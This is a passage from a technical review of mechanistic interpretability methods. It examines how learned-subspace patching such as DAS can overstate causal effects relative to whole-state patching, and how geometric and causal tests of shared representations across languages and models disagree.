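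The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the readout. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The theory also predicted where effects run through attention no better than simple measures such as the existing attention weight. But the counts of sites don't depend on the theory, because they compare two effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured directly.

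### Re-analysing CausalGym

A CausalGym task pairs sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which need "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues patched one direction at a time and scored each patch by the change in the log odds of the two answers. For each method, they took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

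They were already concerned that DAS might succeed by learning the task itself, so they used a control task that replaced the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". They calculated selectivity from effects instead of accuracies.

| Model | DAS, effect | Linear probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Linear probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
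| Pythia-160m | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| Pythia-1b | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has the largest effect at every model size, but the linear probe is more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

Their appendix also gives scores for whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as the reference. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at all nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, and the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740 comparisons. The median ratio for selectivity ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 and exceeded 1 only in the two smallest models. At the other seven sizes, DAS was therefore no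 more selective than whole-state patching on the typical task.

The difference is even clearer on some individual tasks. Pythia-14m is right only 38% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, when choosing between "ever" and "never" after sentence openings such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has". Accordingly, whole-state patching has an effect of just 0.10, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The DAS direction has an effect of 5.50, which multiplies them by about 245. DAS can hardly have found the model's mechanism for making this choice correctly, because the model usually chooses wrong.

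Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a bug in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. The swap has no effect when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the patched position, as they do in ten of the tasks. In the other 19, the code reads the wrong token for 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

They corrected the order and re-ran those 19 tasks on five models with up to 410 million parameters. The difference between class averages now scored 0.96–0.98 times as much as whole-state patching, up from 0.58–0.78, and linear probes rose to 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored 1.9–3.7 times as much as whole-state patching and beat every other method on all 19 tasks. The bug had made the simpler methods look worse than they were, but it didn't cause DAS's lead.

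DAS's larger effect might also have come from finding better positions. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching at the positions where DAS did best. This effect was about the same as at whole-state patching's own best positions, so almost all of the gap remained when the two methods were compared at the same positions.

The re-analysis supports part of what Arora and colleagues inferred from DAS. They had described how information about a negative word in Pythia-1b moves from "that" to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb, and whole-state patching shows the same path. However, at the negative word itself in layers 6 to 8, DAS still gives an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T, while whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of the DAS effect.

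The excess in the sentiment study may be partly due to chance. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the study's code on the same model, the direction scored 114.7%, with a confidence interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Of seven models, only Pythia-410m scored much higher, at 198.8%, and even its interval excluded 100% only without a correction for the small number of prompts.

Benchmarks that use IIA can hide this inflation. If whole-state patching already produces the right answer on every pair, a learned direction cannot score higher, even if it moves the log odds further. At the readout, DAS had significantly higher accuracy in only about half of the cases where its effect exceeded T.

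### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect together with the whole-state effect at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching there, alone and in combination with other positions, and give a confidence interval. At the readout, this effect is T.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training chose, and don't count it by itself as stronger evidence about the site.
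3. If the learned effect is above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. At a single site, the check needs at most five patched runs per test pair. For the movie review, it gives these results, in multiples of T:

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect, attention frozen |
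|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | About 0 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned patch and copying the whole state have matching effects, so the size of the learned effect is not a concern. At the second "I", the learned direction has a small effect that the network doesn't produce there. At the readout, the learned effect is much larger than the effect of copying the whole state, but the difference has nothing to do with attention, because no attention follows.

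The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't establish whether a direction represents the variable. In the three-neuron network, the misleading direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as copying the whole hidden activation. The check would flag GPT-2's residual direction because its effect is larger than that of copying the whole state, although independent evidence links the direction to the heads that write and read the position signal. The check would probably catch the false gender rule for verbs, since copying the whole activation of one singular subject into another should leave the verb singular.

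The whole-state reference can also miss effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so they would not detect an effect that needs three parts together. Their detailed maps cover only small models, though four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three tasks.

### When copying everything is an unfair comparison

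Whole-state patching replaces every variable at a site. This is appropriate when the expected answer is the source's own answer, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, but many experiments are designed to change one variable and leave the others alone.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. Suppose a researcher replaces the part of the "Paris" activation that is supposed to hold its continent with the same part of the "Tokyo" activation. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

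Copying the whole activation can't do well on both parts of the test. If it always replaced every fact, and the two cities had no facts in common, it would score 100% on the first part, 0% on the second and 50% overall. In Llama2-7B, it averaged 40.5% on entities kept out of training, across cities and four other kinds of entity, such as verbs and occupations. DAS averaged 56.5%, and a version that Huang and colleagues also trained to leave the other facts unchanged averaged 60.1%. On this test, we would expect a working method that replaces only part of the activation to score higher than copying all of it.

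Mueller and colleagues found the same problem on this task, since half of their pairs require the answer to stay the same. Their multiple-choice questions show that whether copying the whole activation is a fair reference depends on the variable. When the variable was the answer, copying the whole activation of Gemma-2 2B was 100% accurate at the best layer. When the variable was the position of the correct choice in the list, copying was at most 77% accurate, compared with 93% for DAS. If the source's answer is second in the list, changing only the position should make the model give the letter of the base question's second choice, but copying the whole activation can also transfer the source's letter.

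The same problem arises with the carry in two-digit addition. Copying the whole activation from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 pushes the answer toward 29, whereas removing only the carry should give 81. A low score from copying the whole state is therefore not evidence against a carry variable. The invented rules that Sutter and colleagues used are a better control.

Researchers can still use the whole-state reference in such cases if they choose suitable pairs. For example, in RAVEL they can compare the effects of the learned patch and the whole-state copy on prompts that ask for the fact they intend to change, then test separately whether the other facts stay the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison by using the same question about different cities for the base and source.

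The same issue arises when comparing formats. Copying the activation for "2 + 6" into a run on "three plus four" replaces both the sum and anything that marks the input as digits. If copying at a layer well before the readout produces 8, the later layers can use the digit activation in a run on words without a fitted map. If copying fails but a learned subspace succeeds, the subspace may have separated the sum from the format, or training may have found another way to produce 8. Repeating the comparison with both inputs in words would help distinguish these explanations, because the format stays the same. If the learned subspace still had a much larger effect than the whole activation, inflation would probably explain at least part of its success across formats.

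## Comparisons across languages and models where geometry and causal tests disagree

Researchers can compare two languages inside one model by copying a whole activation, which requires no fitted map. Comparing two separately trained models is harder because one model's later layers usually can't process the other's activations until a researcher converts them. In both settings, a geometric match and a successful causal test don't always occur together.

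### Copying a concept between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the whole activation at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they did this at layers up to 11, the model still favored "lemon" in Chinese. From about layer 12 to layer 16 it favored "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. The output language therefore reaches the last position at an earlier layer than the concept does.

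To move the concept without the language, they copied the activations at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

This doesn't yet show that German and French share a representation. Copying from the first layer onward is much like writing the German word into the French prompt, and the model may simply know how to translate German. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different pairs of languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, the average is

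z_C + the average of the z_ℓ,

and the concept part survives. If concept and language are entangled, they expected an unusable mixture. The average in fact raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, while averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B.

This is good evidence that the same later layers can use a concept from several languages, but weaker evidence that the languages store it in the same coordinates. Suppose a network stores a number in the first entry of an activation vector for German and in the second for French, and the next layer adds the two entries. The activations (7, 0) and (0, 7) both give 7, and so does their average, (3.5, 3.5). Swapping only the first entry would expose the difference. If the French activation for 5, which is (0, 5), receives the first entry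 of the German activation for 7, it becomes (7, 5), and the next layer outputs 12.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the effects of patching in different languages. The patches replace one verb form with another, such as first person singular with second person singular. The average correlation between languages in these effects ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 across eight combinations of verb forms and patching direction. This suggests that similar parts of the network matter in each language, but the values in those parts may not be interchangeable.

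### Synthetic languages with known shared variables

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested coordinates directly by building languages with a known common structure. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which rules expand level by level into words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore have exactly the same upper-level symbols.

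Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next word. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbors in their respective languages, most of all in the middle layers. This was also true when each language had a separately trained transformer.

They then trained a linear probe to read a shared symbol from activations for language A and applied it, unchanged, to language B. Whether the probe transferred depended on code-switching, in which a phrase from one language replaces its counterpart in a sentence of the other. Without code-switched training data, the model developed similar neighborhoods for the two languages, but the probe transferred poorly however much data the model had seen. With code-switching, the probe transferred once the model had seen enough data. If each phrase has a probability ε of being replaced and the training set has P sentences, the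 evidence connecting the languages grows in proportion to εP. Halving the rate of code-switching should therefore double the data required, and the experimental results matched this prediction.

This test used no map between the languages, and the probe was trained without any data from language B. The result shows that a network can put one variable in the same coordinates for two kinds of input, but can also fail to do so even when the neighborhoods match. Natural text contains some mixed-language passages, so real multilingual models may have aligned coordinates too. But a probe doesn't test whether the network uses the variable, and these languages are far simpler than natural ones.

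The theory also predicts that details of each language, carried forward from earlier layers, partly hide what the languages share. Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the previous layer. This made the representations of translations more similar in the first part of the synthetic models and across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The linear map can't have memorised which sentences are translations, because it connects layers rather than languages.

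### Prose and mathematical notation

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, ran a similar probe test on five language models. They wrote examples of 18 kinds of reasoning, such as modular arithmetic and modus ponens, in six forms, including English, Python and mathematical notation. Probes trained on one form identified the kind of reasoning in a different form with 33% to 60% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Each example appeared in every form, so shared numbers or names may explain some of this accuracy.

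Yuan and Su next averaged the activations for each kind of reasoning, found the ten directions along which these averages differ most, and patched only those directions from one form into another. This preserved 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens, compared with 44% to 56% when they patched the whole activation. They conclude that the ten directions are causally sufficient for reasoning across forms.

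However, patching ten random directions preserved about 99%. The base and source contained the same kind of reasoning, so a patch that does nothing would get the best score on this measure. Yuan and Su reply that their directions matter, because removing them changes the model's predictions. That is evidence that the model uses the directions, but it doesn't show that a value from prose can have the same effect in notation. Researchers could test this by copying in a different kind of reasoning and checking whether the output changes to match.

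### Heads that group by concept and heads that drive the answer

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models by a geometric test and a causal test. The prompts gave examples of seven relations, such as a word and its antonym, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. The geometric test measured how well a head's outputs grouped by relation regardless of format. The causal test measured how much copying a head's output from a normal prompt into one with scrambled examples raised the probability of the right answer. In each model, the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

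A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the top causal heads. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Concept vectors, which come from the heads on the geometric list, were much more similar across formats, but patching those heads did little to restore the right answer.

Concept vectors can still affect the output when the relation is already in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Adding the concept vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. Adding the function vector from the same prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with one. The format-independent representation therefore seems able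 to strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but not to introduce one.

### One rotation between monolingual models

Two separately trained models have no reason to use the same axes, so a comparison of directions has to begin with a map.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used small language models, each trained on only one of nine languages. For every pair of languages, they fitted maps to about 4,000 translated sentence pairs and tested the maps on about 1,000 other pairs. The table gives averages for the final layer.

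| Map | Correct translation retrieved | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear map with an offset | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The flexible maps have smaller errors but retrieve fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps distort the angles that retrieval depends on. Length and topic may help the rotation find the right sentence, but it can't have memorised the test pairs.

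They then tested the same rotation causally. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is", took its activations at "France", and rotated them. They inserted the rotated activations into another model's run on a prompt about a different country, at that country's name and from a chosen layer onward. They counted any rise in the probability of "Paris" as a success.

| Inserted activation | Success across five target languages |
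|---|---|
| The target model's own activation for France | 76–98% |
| English activation, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | About 50% |
| English activation, not rotated | Below 50% |

Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation to whole sentences without using either model's outputs, so training on the output cannot have inflated this result. But their measure of success is lenient. They describe the patch as flipping the prediction, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would also count as a success. They also chose the starting layer for each language partly by how well the rotation worked there. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation from English to German beat random vectors on all seven factual relations they tried, though the difference was clear only for the four largest sets.

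A rotated activation might also encode only that the country is different, without specifying which one, and this could raise the probability of every capital except the original. Comparing the probability of "Paris" with that of a third country's capital would test this. Fitting a rotation to shuffled translations would show how much of the effect depends on the correct pairing.

### English in bilingual and English-only models

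Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 matched models with 310 million parameters, either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They fitted rotations between models to 3,000 common English words and then compared 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts. A model might, for example, place "wedding dress" nearer to "red" or nearer to "white". If x is the concept's activation and u is the unit vector from one end of the contrast to the other, the difference between models A and B is

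|x_A·u_A − x_B·u_B|.

The table gives average differences after subtracting the ordinary difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds. Word embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer.

| Measure of difference | Word embeddings | Deeper states |
|---|---|---|
| Position along contrasts, after a rotation | 0.014 | 0.386 |
| Position along contrasts, after a more flexible linear map | 0.021 | 0.580 |
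| Nearest neighbors, after a rotation | 0.029 | 0.015 |

The embeddings nearly matched in their positions along the contrasts, but the deeper states did not. The difference was largest in the middle layers, even after Mukherjee and colleagues scaled every vector to length one. When compared by nearest neighbors, however, the deeper states differed slightly less than the embeddings, so it would be too strong to say in general that the deeper states don't match.

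The rotation appears to have no effect on these figures. It turns x_A and u_A together, which leaves their dot product unchanged, and it doesn't change which concepts are neighbors. This would explain why rotations fitted to the embeddings and to the deeper states gave identical results. The study therefore compares how concepts are arranged inside each model, and no choice of rotation could create or remove the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the difference changes what the models write.

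### Sixteen models before and after a decision

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models encode questions similarly but reason differently.

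The numbers don't clearly support this. Much of the similarity before the decision may have nothing to do with training, because models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", so the later drop must depend heavily on which layers count as coming after the decision. The last layers also prepare the next token, so models with different vocabularies could diverge there even if they had reasoned in the same way, just as the synthetic languages become less similar in the final layers of a single model.

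For the causal test, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to the others. The probe's predictions were right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from the activations changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 main models had solved. There were only five such problems, so this is about one answer out of 70. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, the removal changed 5.5% of answers.

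Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. They may be right, but a model can solve a problem without using any signal of whether it will succeed, so the ablation provides little evidence about what else the models share. A better test would ablate a variable that the answer depends on, such as an intermediate total in a sum.

### Fitting the map to transfer in both directions

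Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, introduced a method that makes causal transfer part of the comparison. It learns one rotation for each model, Q₁ and Q₂, each with an overall scale, and exchanges a chosen set of the rotated coordinates. A patch from model 2 into model 1 produces

Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂],

where D keeps the exchanged coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training includes patches from each model into the other and between two runs of the same model. The reported score is the IIA on held-out data for the worst of these four directions.

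Most of the tests used small networks that receive between 1 and 20 items and must then output the same number of tokens. Behavior transferred well between training runs of recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next. Between a recurrent network and a transformer, the states looked similar by CKA, but transfer was poor. Earlier work had shown that the transformer recomputes the number of items at every step from the earlier tokens instead of storing it, so changing its state at one step doesn't change that number. For the input embeddings, by contrast, one similarity measure gave low scores but transfer was high.

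Requiring a map to work both ways excludes many that work only one way, but the training still uses the outputs. For example, with two copies of the three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues used, exchanging values along the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, would earn a perfect score because it gives the right output within each copy and between them. Grant acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove activity that is irrelevant to the behavior.

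### The four possible outcomes

| Geometric match | Causal transfer | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Monolingual models after a rotation (Zhou and colleagues) | Both models arrange the content alike, and the receiving layers can use it once the map has converted it |
| Yes | No | States of a recurrent network and a transformer (Grant) | The arrangement is similar, but there is no evidence of shared use at this site |
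| No | Yes | Input embeddings of the same networks (Grant) | The receiving layers can use the content despite a different arrangement, or the fitted map supplied the effect |
| No | No | Monolingual models without a rotation (Zhou and colleagues) | There is no evidence of sharing at this site with this map, though another site or map might reveal some |

The first and last rows describe the same models, but allowing a rotation changes the outcome. A result therefore means little unless researchers state which maps they allowed.

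### Why the tests disagree

Similarity scores give most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, but the output may depend on other directions. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet a layer that outputs only the sign of the second entry gives opposite results for them. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a similar case, in which final-layer states look similar but swapping them largely determines what the model predicts. A high similarity score can also come with no transfer, because two inputs can agree along many directions that don't affect later layers.

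A causal test can fail when the same content is encoded in different coordinates. The unrotated English activations did worse than random vectors, perhaps because they clearly represented something else in the receiving model. A low similarity score doesn't rule out a common role either, as the nearly perpendicular function vectors show, because later layers can respond to more than one direction.

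Redundant copies mostly affect ablation. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the log odds of the right answer. The answer's probability is 99.8% with both heads and 95.3% with only one, so removing one doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both. Opiełka and colleagues consider it possible that the heads behind concept vectors are a backup of this kind. Redundancy could also explain some of the low rates that Usama and Chang found. Measuring probabilities instead of changed answers would make the test more sensitive.

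The result also depends on where activations are copied. In the translation prompts, the concept has not reached the last position by layer 11, so copying that position's activation cannot transfer it. Copying at the word itself has little effect if it starts only at layer 16, because by then most of the transfer of information from the word to the last position is over. Someone who tested only one of these sites could conclude that German and French share nothing, even though the concept transfers easily at another site in the same model.

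Finally, a map fitted to outputs can make transfer succeed even when the activations don't correspond. This can happen in model stitching, which trains a map from a layer of one network into a layer of another. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used stitching to compare layers within the same image network. With maps trained on the task, a layer came out as most similar to itself only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another. With maps fitted to the activations, it did so every time. They attribute the failures to activations outside the range that the receiving layers normally get.

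### What a required rotation implies

Needing a rotation to align two models' activations is not evidence against similarity, because each model's axes are arbitrary. If one rotation works on new sentences, tasks and positions in the text, the models probably arrange much of their content alike. Needing a new rotation for every task would suggest a much looser resemblance. In either case the researcher supplies the rotation, so "shared" means only that one model's activations can be translated into the other's.

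Inside one model, the same later layers receive both inputs without the researcher's rotation. If the activations for "3 + 4" and "three plus four" match only after a rotation, their coordinates differ at that site. The network could still read each format separately, as in the example that adds two entries, convert one format into the other in a later layer, or use only one of them. Researchers can look for a conversion by checking whether the two inputs match without a rotation in later layers. They can test whether the network reads the formats separately by ablating each format's directions and seeing which answers change.

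A fixed offset between languages is a less serious problem than a rotation. If every French activation equals the corresponding German one plus the same vector, moving from one concept to another changes the activations in the same direction in both languages, so a linear probe trained on one language would need at most a new threshold to work on the other.

The text and image subspaces that Juan and colleagues compared are an intermediate case, because they transferred in part even without a rotation.

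A monitor trained on English prompts should work on Swahili without refitting if the coordinates agree across the two languages. If the languages match only after a rotation, the monitor may miss what it was trained to detect until someone fits that rotation, which usually requires the same sentences in both languages.
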